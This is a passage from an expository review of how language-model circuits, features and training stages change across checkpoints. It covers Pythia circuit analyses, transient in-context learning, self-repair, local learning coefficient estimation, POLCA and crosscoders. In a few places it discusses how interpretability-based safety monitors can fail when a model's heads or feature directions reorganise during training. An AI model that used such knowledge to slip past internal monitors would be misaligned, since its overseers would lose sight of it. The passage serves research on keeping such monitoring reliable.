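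In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already looked for both kinds of change in Pythia models. They tracked circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were subject–verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing a date range with a later year, and identifying an indirect object. In an example of the last task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary".

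They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. To test a candidate, they replaced the activations on every connection outside it with those from an altered prompt. In the example above, the altered prompt has Mary giving the drink, which makes "John" the right answer. If the model still favours "Mary", the connections inside the circuit must be carrying the relevant information. They had first ranked the connections with a gradient-based method, because testing each one separately at every checkpoint would have taken too long.

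In Pythia-160M, different attention heads took over the same roles during training while performance stayed steady. One head became a name-mover head, which attends to the right name and copies it, after 4 billion tokens, but abruptly stopped doing this at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), also lost its role, and a head six layers later became stronger in that role at exactly the same time.

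To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the final Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects. Induction heads detect that John has already appeared. Inhibition heads use that information to steer later heads away from John. Name-mover heads then copy Mary, while copy-suppression heads lower John's score.

At each checkpoint, they used functional tests to find whichever heads were playing these roles, then measured how much of each step depended on them. For example, they measured the link from the inhibition heads to the name movers by dividing the inhibition heads' effect on the name movers by that of all earlier heads. If training had replaced this algorithm, heads that fitted none of the roles would have contributed more, and the ratio would have fallen.

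Once the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed fairly steady in both Pythia-160M and the larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step. This is good evidence that the broad algorithm stayed the same while the heads carrying it out changed. But at a ratio of 60 per cent, heads with no assigned role account for the other 40 per cent of the effect, and they could start working differently without changing the ratio much. Tigges and colleagues ran this check only on the indirect-object task, and they caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

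Tigges and colleagues also found no clear trend in circuit size during training, whereas Yao and colleagues found a steep early decline. The results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Tigges and colleagues treated each multilayer perceptron as one unit, although each in Pythia-1B contains 8,192 neurons. A circuit could go from using hundreds of neurons to a few dozen and still include the same perceptrons.

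At a coarse level of description, Pythia-1B kept its agreement algorithm, because it still registered the number, carried it forward and chose a verb. A more detailed description would include a new step, the relay through the preposition.

### In-context learning that appears and fades

Some networks change the algorithm they use during training while still giving the right answers. In-context learning means solving a task using information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that a transformer could acquire this ability and then lose it, even as its training loss kept falling. In 2025, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyse in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no multilayer perceptrons (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*).

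Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by an unlabelled third image. The third image always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from the matching example or remember each class's label. Both methods give the same answers on the training data, so those answers can't show which method the network is using.

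Singh and colleagues told the two methods apart by swapping the two labels in the prompt. A network that copies from the matching example will give the swapped label, whereas one that relies on memory will give the label from training. At first, the network mostly followed the prompt. The two strategies coexisted from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the network eventually relied on memory alone.

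The winning strategy, however, was a hybrid that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had stored in its weights which label went with each image, but it needed to copy that label from the prompt. When the right label appeared in the prompt, the network usually found it, even if it was attached to the wrong image. When the label was absent, the network scored barely above chance.

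They traced the switch to the first layer. While the network learned from context, the two layers formed an induction circuit, in which the first-layer heads attended to the previous position. As the hybrid took over, those heads began attending to their own positions instead. The second-layer heads still selected a label and copied it to the output, but they now selected the label that the network had memorised for the image.

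To confirm this, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints. They put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint after the initial circuit formed, the network still behaved much as it originally had. When they froze the first layer at a chosen checkpoint and let the second layer follow its recorded course, the behaviour almost stopped changing. These tests give stronger evidence than attention patterns alone because they show which layer controls the change.

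The hybrid strategy also helped its competitor form. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data whose labels changed in every sequence, which made memory useless. Its learning stalled for a long time, but when they gave it the second layer from the finished hybrid network, it quickly learned to use context.

That second layer might have been useful only because the donor network had once learned from context. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with donors trained on data that ruled out learning from context. Second layers taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into the donor's training still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the hybrid had fully formed, learning from context never appeared, even on data that allowed it.

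A small mathematical model reproduces this mixture of help and competition:

L = (‖a*⊗b*⊗c* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d*⊗b*⊗c* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

Here a, b, c and d are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and the starred versions are their targets. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another, so a mechanism works only when all its parts match their targets. Learning from context needs a, b and c, while the hybrid needs d, b and c. The shared parts b and c represent the second layer. The term with α penalises having a and d together, because both compete for the first layer. The term with μ makes the context mechanism slightly worse in the long run.

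The tradeoff is visible if each list contains one number with a target of 1, b and c have reached their targets, and μ and α are both 0.1. The loss is 1.1 when a and d are both 0. It is 0.1 when a = 1 and d = 0, so learning from context removes most of the loss, and it is 0 when a = 0 and d = 1. Singh and colleagues made d eight times as long as a, which slows d's growth. In their simulation, a first approached its target and then fell back to zero as d replaced it.

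According to the model, if μ were zero, the faster mechanism would have no long-run disadvantage, so learning from context should last. The researchers suspected that the disadvantage came from having to match two different images of the same character, so they made the matching example identical to the third image. Learning from context then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, although the ordinary version of that transformer hadn't fully lost the ability by the end of its run either.

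### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Heads in language models can also change function. According to Barez and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that some induction heads later become function-vector heads. An induction head copies from earlier in the text, while a function-vector head produces a compact representation of the task shared by the examples in a prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model can't produce "slow" by copying, because the word hasn't appeared yet, but it can by using a representation of "give the opposite".

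Barez and colleagues report that function-vector heads come to dominate few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The hypothesis that induction heads account for most learning from context may therefore describe an early stage of training better than the finished model, at least for few-shot tasks. An ablation late in training could also show that a former induction head matters without showing that it still does induction.

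### Self-repair

Ablation provides the main evidence of which head does a job at a given checkpoint. The hydra effect, also called self-repair, can distort that evidence because other components make up for part of what the researcher removed.

Copy-suppression heads show how this can happen. They lower the score of a token that earlier components already favour strongly. Suppose a name-mover head adds 4 points to the right name's lead over the wrong one, another head adds 1, and a suppression head then halves the total to 2.5. If the name mover is ablated, the suppression head halves the other head's 1 point to 0.5. The lead falls by only 2 points, although the name mover contributed 4.

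If a backup head is inactive while the name mover works but adds 4 points when the name mover is gone, ablating the name mover makes no difference. The name mover then looks dispensable, even though it supplied most of the answer in the intact network. Removing both heads together would reveal this, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of heads, and a researcher may not know which ones to pair.

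The five neurons that work against the correct verb in Pythia-1B probably cause some self-repair as well. Ablating them increased the agreement gap by about 25 per cent. They respond to the number information that reaches the verb's position, much of it through L13 H7, so ablating that head should also weaken their effect. The head's necessity of 67 per cent is therefore a net figure, and its direct contribution may be larger.

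Self-repair is less likely to have created the apparent handover between heads. If L15 H7 and L13 H7 had been backups for each other, each would have looked unimportant on its own midway through the change, and their scores would have dipped together. Instead, the scores of the three main heads add up to between 77 and 87 at every checkpoint from step 5,000 onwards. This looks more like a gradual transfer of influence, but it is only suggestive because such scores don't have to add up neatly.

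Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network, with the weights fixed, while a handover during training happens over thousands of steps as the weights change. Tigges and colleagues did not test whether the two are connected, but they think it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance steady when a head loses its role, since other heads could cover for it before training adjusts them further.

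### What an explanation from one checkpoint can support

Suppose a safety team had studied Pythia-1B at step 5,000 and attached a monitor to L15 H7, then the main carrier of the subject's number. By the end of training that head scored 4 per cent, so the team would have been monitoring a nearly unused head while the model still made its verbs agree. An intervention that ablated the head would have failed for the same reason.

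A monitor on the subject neurons would have worked for longer, since most of the important ones from step 18,000 were still important at the end, but it would have failed completely in the run with the loss spike at step 83,000. A general description of the algorithm appears to stay accurate longest, at least for indirect objects, and Tigges and colleagues reasonably conclude that studying one checkpoint can teach researchers about others. But a general description doesn't specify which head a monitor should read. The handwritten-character network shows that even the algorithm can change while the answers to ordinary inputs stay correct.

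Barez and colleagues recommend retesting an explanation on neighbouring checkpoints and on runs with different random seeds. For a known behaviour, this can take little computing time. Yao and colleagues needed about 40 seconds on one graphics processor to rank all of Pythia-1B's neurons at one position, and one or two seconds for each test of necessity or sufficiency. At that speed, retesting all 128 heads would take minutes. Rebuilding the 18-neuron circuit would take longer because it depended on human judgement. Before any of these tests can begin, someone must choose a behaviour and write the sentence pairs for it.

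## Detecting a reorganisation without knowing what to look for

All the tests described so far begin with a known task. A researcher who tests only verb agreement won't notice that a model has changed how it matches brackets. Other methods use only the weights and the loss, so researchers can apply them to a series of checkpoints without knowing what the network is learning. These methods can show that a network changed, and sometimes where, but researchers need separate experiments to find out what changed.

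### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the data constrain a model's weights. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

Take a single weight w whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the settings with a loss below some small number ε lie between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4). Lowering ε from 1 to 0.0001 shrinks the first range from 2 to 0.02, but the second only from 2 to 0.2. With many weights, the length becomes a volume, and for small ε

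volume(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (Some cases have an extra logarithmic factor.) So λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0.

When weights affect the loss independently, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A loss of w₁² + w₂², with a third weight unused, also has an LLC of 1, so different losses can have the same LLC. Multiplying the loss by 100 changes c but not λ. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore compare the LLC to a count of effective parameters, with each fully constrained parameter contributing a half.

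The LLC is attractive for tracking reorganisation because relabelling doesn't change it. If the loss of the two-weight toy network is (w₁w₂ − 6)², it is zero along the curve of equivalent settings and rises roughly with the square of the distance from the curve. The LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the curve, so it stays the same as the weights drift from (6, 1) to (2.45, 2.45).

The theory also gives a reason to expect learning in stages. In Bayesian inference, which weighs weight settings by how well they explain the data, the preferred region after n examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

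n · L + λ · log n

where L is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 50. With 5,000 examples the totals are 585 and 676, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 they are 1,092 and 961, and the complex one wins. The preference switches at about 7,100 examples. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, though, and Hoogland and colleagues use this result only as an analogy.

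### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual method samples weight settings near a checkpoint w* and measures how much worse they are on average:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here E[L(w)] is the average loss of the sampled settings, and nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. We can check the formula for one weight, drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)). If the loss is w², the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

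To draw the samples, researchers repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards the checkpoint. The pull is necessary because the sampled weights could otherwise drift to a different solution, but it distorts the estimate. For a loss that rises like a square, each direction contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

instead of exactly ½, where μ is the curvature (how sharply the loss bends in that direction) and γ is the strength of the pull.

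In the toy network, the curvature across the curve is 74 at (6, 1) and 24 at (2.45, 2.45). With nβ = 10 and γ = 100, the estimated LLC falls from 0.44 to 0.35 during the drift, although the true value stays at 0.5. An observer might mistake this fall for the network becoming simpler. With nβ raised to 1,000, the fall almost disappears, and the estimates are 0.499 and 0.498. In a real network, a larger nβ requires smaller steps, so the sampler takes much longer to explore nearby parameters.

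Hoogland and colleagues describe several ways the settings can fail. If the loss has too much influence on each step, the estimate explodes. If the steps are too small, the estimate doesn't settle within the run. If the pull is too weak, the samples escape to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail at earlier checkpoints. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint usually isn't at one, but they still got stable estimates when the pull was strong enough. Their calculations for a language model with only about 3 million weights took around 200 hours on one graphics processor.

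### Stages in two small transformers

That language model had two layers of attention heads and no multilayer perceptrons. Hoogland and colleagues estimated its LLC throughout training and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly levelled off between rises or falls. They used the plateaus to divide training into five stages, then searched for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure that coincided with the stages.

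| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context |
| 5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

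During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit also began writing to and reading from the same part of the residual stream, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns or in any measured output.

The third stage is odd because the LLC fell while a new structure was forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain the fall, but they did not investigate this. The example with two competing solutions doesn't explain it either, since it describes a move to a more complex solution.

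The second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, received pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. It first learned to answer zero, the best guess that ignores the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to infer the rule from context. From step 40,000 to 320,000, the local learning coefficient (LLC) fell steeply while predictions on typical inputs kept improving. Many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales activations before the output, shrank to zero, and the network's answer came to depend on only a few dimensions. Over the same period, its predictions got worse on inputs much larger than usual.

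An observer who tracked only typical inputs would have seen steady improvement. The falling LLC showed that the network was changing in some other way, but Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests to find that it was losing accuracy on large inputs. They conjecture that the shrinking weights partly explain the fall in the LLC, because many parameters no longer affect the output.

In the same network, standard measures of curvature did not show the clear stage boundaries that appeared in the LLC. This supports the claim that the LLC captures information that those measures do not. Similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated both training runs with other random seeds.

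A single number for the whole network cannot show where a change happened. In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced a refined LLC, which varies the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the refined version could separate the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew. Others have since applied the LLC and related measures to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. But nobody had checked measurements of single components at that scale against a circuit identified by other means.

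### A check against a known circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues made this comparison in Pythia-1B, using all 154 of its published checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears. The researchers therefore knew the correct value of every intermediate result.

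Pythia-1B learned the task only partly. Where a closing bracket came next, its top prediction was correct 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first at 86 per cent of these positions.

Ji and colleagues used ablations and related interventions, without LLC estimates, to identify 26 of the model's 144 heads and multilayer perceptrons as the circuit. Early components encode the brackets and update a representation of the stack. Later ones read off which type of bracket must close and turn that into a prediction. When the researchers removed the stack information from the components that write it, accuracy on fresh strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. This is good evidence that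 the circuit uses the stack information.

#### The sampling problem

The usual sampling method failed badly at this size. In Ji and colleagues' initial sweep, the final model's average loss on closing brackets was 1.38 at the checkpoint and 10.56 at the sampled settings. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampled models had lost nearly all their ability at the task.

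The settings recommended by a standard software library did not solve the problem. They moved weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and every sampling run left the region where the model's predictions remained roughly the same. At the smaller step size, most LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A pull strong enough to keep the samples close left the loss with almost no effect on where they went, so they reflected little besides the pull and the noise. These failures show that an LLC curve needs a check on how far the samples moved. Some earlier estimates may still be valid, because other studies may have used better-suited settings.

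Ji and colleagues instead nudged one component's weights in random directions and kept only nudges that barely affected the predictions; accuracy, for instance, could change by no more than two percentage points. Within that region, the loss rose almost exactly as the square of the nudge's size. The w⁴-type effects, which the LLC is meant to capture and curvature misses, typically made up about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. For a model of this size, a carefully restricted LLC estimate is therefore close to a measurement of curvature. This weakens the case for the LLC that Hoogland and colleagues' small regression model had supported.

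#### Did the measurements follow the circuit?

The researchers compared three measurements with the effect of ablating each component. The Fisher trace sums the curvature across all of a component's weights and shows how strongly predictions respond to small random changes to them. The direction count estimates how many independent directions the data constrain. The gain Fisher measures how strongly predictions respond when the component's whole output becomes slightly larger or smaller.

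The table gives the typical correlation between changes in each measurement and changes in ablation effects from one checkpoint to the next. A value of 1 would mean that both sets of changes have the same rank order. The researchers first controlled for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

| Measurement | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the median effect across all components |
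|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Direction count | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The two columns show that the Fisher trace has a correlation of 0.51 with the component it was supposed to describe, but correlates almost as strongly with the course of the model as a whole. It can indicate that the model is changing, but it is a poor guide to where the change is happening.

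The direction count is more specific to each component, but it did worst on the 26 circuit components, which mattered most for the task. Among them, its correlation with their own ablation effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by having a larger effect along directions the data already constrained, which doesn't raise the count.

The gain Fisher did very well, but it is close to an ablation. The researcher turns a component up or down a little, rather than switching it off, and measures the effect. The method's success shows that small and large interventions on the output usually give similar results. It is little evidence of whether the geometry of the weights can reveal a mechanism.

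Even a real change in a component's Fisher trace may originate elsewhere in the model. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models by combining weights from an earlier and a later checkpoint. They found that the late rise in the Fisher trace came mainly from changes in each component's inputs from earlier parts of the model. On their own, the component's new weights would typically have lowered the trace slightly.

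The results also depended heavily on the text. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between components' LLC estimates and their ablation effects was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings. On brackets in natural text it was 0.16, and slightly negative among attention heads alone. The natural sample had only 177 scored positions, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. When they measured nudges in absolute units instead of relative to the typical size of the weights, the two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. So the agreement between LLC estimates and ablation effects depends partly on a choice of units that the theory doesn't determine.

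#### Two changes in the bracket circuit

Ablations showed clearer signs of reorganisation. In a version of the task with two types of bracket, Ji and colleagues started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80 per cent of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one.

| Training step | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
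|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components needed | 24 | 22 | 16 | 17 | 13 |

This resembles the shrinking set of neurons for verb agreement in the same model, though here the units are whole heads and perceptrons. The search added whichever component helped most at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest set. The 80 per cent target is relative to each checkpoint's own performance. As with the neurons, the fall from 24 to 13 components shows only that the effect became more concentrated.

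The components also exchanged roles. Ablating head 4 in layer 7 weakened the model's preference for the right bracket at step 1,000 but strengthened it at step 32,000. In the same layer, head 5 was prominent at step 3,000, and head 2 still contributed positively at the end.

The eight heads in the first layer changed differently. For the version with four types of bracket, the next table shows how much the preference for the correct bracket fell when the researchers ablated all eight heads at once, and the sum of the decreases when they ablated each head separately.

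| Training step | All eight ablated together | Sum of eight separate ablations |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000 the heads were vital as a group, but removing any one did little damage. By the end of training, the effects of removing each head separately almost added up to the effect of removing them all together. In a similar evaluation, the intact model's preference for the right bracket was nearly identical at those two checkpoints, 3.55 and 3.54. Someone looking only at its outputs would have had no reason to suspect that the heads no longer compensated for one another's removal.

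Curvature did not reveal this change either. The sum of the eight Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate ablation effects (0.71) but had almost no correlation with the effect of the joint ablation (0.03). According to singular learning theory, the LLC estimate for the whole group should be lower than the sum of the separate estimates when the heads constrain the output in overlapping ways. It was about 2 per cent lower at step 32,000, when the ablations showed strong redundancy, and 6 per cent lower at the end, when most of the redundancy had gone. This kind of overlap is evidently different from the ability of one head to compensate for the loss of another.

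### Splitting the loss into separate curves

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, start from the loss instead of the volume around a checkpoint. They argue that abrupt improvements happen throughout training, but averaging the loss across examples hides them. Looking at the loss on each example helps, because different examples depend on different skills. But a single example may need several skills that the model learns at different times, so even its loss curve can hide the separate improvements.

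Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) extends an earlier technique, loss change allocation. The earlier technique assigns each weight a share of the change in average loss, calculated by multiplying how far the weight moved by the slope of the loss in that direction. POLCA does this separately for each example, and for directions in which many weights move together. It has three steps.

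At each checkpoint, the researchers choose a few directions in which the average loss curves most sharply, excluding any already chosen. They expect small movements in these directions to make a large difference to what the model gets right. Some of these directions only reflect oscillating weights, so the researchers discard any along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run.

**Split each example's loss change.** For every example and every direction, they multiply the slope of that example's loss by the distance the weights moved, and add a correction for curvature. Suppose that between two checkpoints the weights move 0.1 along direction A and 0.2 along direction B. Ignoring the correction, two examples might look like this:

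| | Slope along A | Slope along B | Change from A | Change from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Example 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Both losses fall by 0.2, so their ordinary curves look the same. The split shows that movement along A lowered the first example's loss a lot and movement along B raised it a little, while both movements lowered the second example's loss equally.

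Adding up these changes over training gives one curve per example for each direction. For each direction separately, a clustering algorithm groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, so one example can belong to several groups. If the loss on a group's examples drops at the same time along the same direction, those examples may depend on the same new skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small language model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the examples by digit position, such as units or tens. POLCA recovered these groups and also identified the skill of carrying. Getting the tens digit right in 256 + 178 takes both the skill for that position and carrying, and an ordinary loss curve combines the two. Kangaslahti and colleagues also report interpretable clusters in a model trained on English text.

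Addition is a good test because the researchers knew in advance which skills it requires. It is also an easy one, because carrying is an obvious label to look for. With ordinary text, someone has to examine each cluster and decide what its members have in common, and people can often find a theme in a group of examples after the fact.

The definition of a breakthrough is also broad. Kangaslahti and colleagues date it to when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if, on average across a group, that moment falls where the ordinary loss is flat. Any changing curve has a moment of greatest acceleration, so the date alone doesn't show that anything abrupt happened. Evidence for that has to come from the shapes of the curves and the meaning of the clusters.

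POLCA also uses only changes in loss. In Pythia-1B, the first-layer heads stopped compensating for one another while performance at the two main checkpoints was almost identical. POLCA might detect a change like that if a fall in loss along one direction had offset a rise along another, but it would have nothing to cluster if the loss on every example had stayed level along every direction.

Hidden Markov models take cruder inputs. A researcher records a few metrics during training, such as the size and spread of the weights, and assumes that the run is always in one of a small number of hidden states. Each state has typical values for the metrics and fixed probabilities of switching to the others. A fitting procedure estimates the states and assigns one to each checkpoint, so a reorganisation should appear as a move between states. This takes little compute and makes many runs easy to compare,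 but someone still has to investigate what each state represents. Relabelling can also change the metrics, as it did the sum of squared weights in the toy network, so a new state doesn't always mean a new mechanism.

### Evidence collected after the event

Most of the evidence for these methods is retrospective. Researchers find a bend in a curve, search the network for something that changed at about the same time, and report the match. Many things change during training and there are many ways to measure them, so some matches will be coincidences.

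Hoogland and colleagues placed their stage boundaries using the LLC alone, which is better than choosing them to fit known events. But their stages cover the whole of training, so any change must fall inside one of them, and matches at the boundaries are more informative. For example, the language model came closest to predicting from the current token alone around the end of the first stage. They call their evidence preliminary and say future work should look for a causal connection.

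Ji and colleagues answer part of the objection. They identified the circuit without using the geometry, fixed their method before comparing the two across training, and excluded from the main statistics the six checkpoints they had used to choose settings. They also got similar results when they repeated the measurements on fresh bracket strings. These precautions make it unlikely that they picked out chance matches. But they compared changes in geometry with changes in ablation effects over the same interval, so their correlations give no advance warning. Their results also come from one training run of one model.

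Their work shows how a match can mislead. The original sampling method, which had pushed the model close to random guessing, still produced estimates that followed the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.46 over the whole of training but only 0.02 between neighbouring checkpoints. The two curves shared a slow trend, but the estimate did not show when the representation was improving.

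There has been some work on predicting grokking, such as *Predicting grokking long before it happens*, a 2024 workshop paper by Notsawo and co-workers that Hoogland and colleagues cite. None of the three studies ran a convincing test of the LLC or POLCA, which would fix an alarm rule in advance, apply it to new training runs as they happened, and count the missed changes and false alarms.

The current methods are not designed to detect a reorganisation during training. POLCA requires a finished run, because Kangaslahti and colleagues choose which directions to keep by comparing the loss at the start and end of training. The LLC can be computed from the current checkpoint alone, but Hoogland and colleagues find plateaus in a smoothed curve of the whole run. Someone watching the LLC during training could recognise a plateau only after the curve had started to rise or fall again, when the next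 stage was already under way.

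## Following individual features from one checkpoint to the next

A researcher who finds a feature for plural nouns at one checkpoint may not find it in the same direction 10,000 steps later. Training changes both the weights that write the feature and the weights that read it, so its direction can change while its meaning stays the same. In a network whose activations have only two numbers, for example, plural nouns might add (3, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0, 3) at the second, with later layers adjusted to match. The network would treat plural nouns as before, but a monitor that read only the first number would no longer detect them.

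The obvious way to match features is to train a sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and pair the entries whose directions are most alike. Likeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the two-number example it is 0, the same as for two unrelated features. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found similarly large turns in a real model, Pythia-160M, where most features turned by almost a right angle around step 1,000.

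Even when the model has not changed, a feature may have no counterpart in the second dictionary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point to earlier evidence that dictionaries with different random seeds contain partly different features. (Some researchers doubt that they need such dictionaries at all and study single neurons instead.)

### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

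One solution is to start training each dictionary from the finished dictionary for the previous checkpoint, as in SAE-Track, a method that Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. Activations usually change only a little between neighbouring checkpoints, so most entries should stay close to where they were and keep their numbers. Later dictionaries also need much less training text. In one example with Pythia-410M, the first dictionary needed 300 million tokens and each later one needed 5 or 15 million.

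Xu and colleagues found features for single tokens, such as "century", even before training. This is expected, because every token starts with its own random embedding, so the network can already tell tokens apart. Features for broader concepts took longer to appear. One responded to both "authentication" and "getRole()", which are related in meaning but spelled differently. The researchers followed 256 randomly chosen features. Some kept responding to the same token, some moved to a different token or concept, and some went from noise to a recognisable meaning. A feature for the word "firm" at first responded to both "a firm threat" and "the US firm", but by the end of training the examples it responded to most strongly were all about companies.

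To measure how a feature forms, the researchers took the passages that activated it most strongly at the end of training. At earlier checkpoints, they calculated how similar the activations for those passages were to one another, then subtracted the similarity for random passages. If the chosen passages had an average similarity of 0.7 and random ones 0.4, the score would be 0.3. Token features scored high from the start, while concept features started low, rose gradually and levelled off. Because the passages come from the final checkpoint, this method cannot detect a feature that formed halfway through training and then disappeared.

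The features' directions also settled in stages, but later than their meanings. Many features kept changing direction after the passages that activated them had stopped changing noticeably. However, human annotators judged whether a meaning was stable, and they could have missed subtle changes in how the network used a feature.

Xu and colleagues worried that the order of the chain might have produced these results, since early features could use up entries that later ones needed. They ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint and found the same overall pattern. This supports the general account of forming, drifting and settling, but doesn't prove that each entry followed a single feature throughout. When an entry moves from one concept to another, the network's feature may have changed, or the entry may have shifted to a different feature that already existed. The researchers present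 SAE-Track as a tool for studying training, and say it can't guarantee strict tracking of every feature.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. Every checkpoint processes the same text. The crosscoder combines their activations to calculate one strength for each feature, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations using a separate set of directions. In the two-number example, a single entry with a strength of 3 and the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would reproduce both activations. A feature is identified by the text on which it becomes active, so its direction can change between checkpoints.

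Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained their crosscoders to minimise a joint loss:

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i · ‖d_i,c‖

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c and x̂_c is its reconstruction. The strength of feature i is f_i, and d_i,c is its direction at that checkpoint. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to how much it adds at each checkpoint, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, giving the feature a direction there would worsen the reconstruction and increase the penalty, so training shrinks that direction to nearly zero.

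The length of a feature's direction, called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is the length at the second divided by the sum of both lengths. For example, lengths of 1 and 3 give 0.75. A value near 0.5 means the feature is about equally strong in both checkpoints.

A strong feature may still be irrelevant to the task under study. Bayazit and colleagues therefore introduced the relative indirect effect (RelIE), which compares how much a feature matters for one task at each checkpoint:

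share at c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| over all checkpoints

A feature's effect is how much setting its strength to zero would change the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, measured in log-probability. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients at ten evenly spaced points between zero and the feature's actual strength.

To test the estimates, the researchers ablated the ten most important features for each task, one at a time, at pairs of checkpoints. RelIE's rank correlation with the ratio of the measured effects averaged 0.95 in both Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. For the relative decoder norm, the averages were 0.79 and 0.84, respectively. The norm is a fair guide to which checkpoint relies more on a feature, but RelIE is clearly better.

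### Features that appear, fade and return

Bayazit and colleagues applied the method to three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. For each model, they chose a few checkpoints at which task accuracy or the activations had changed noticeably, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer. The tasks tested agreement, mostly between subject and verb.

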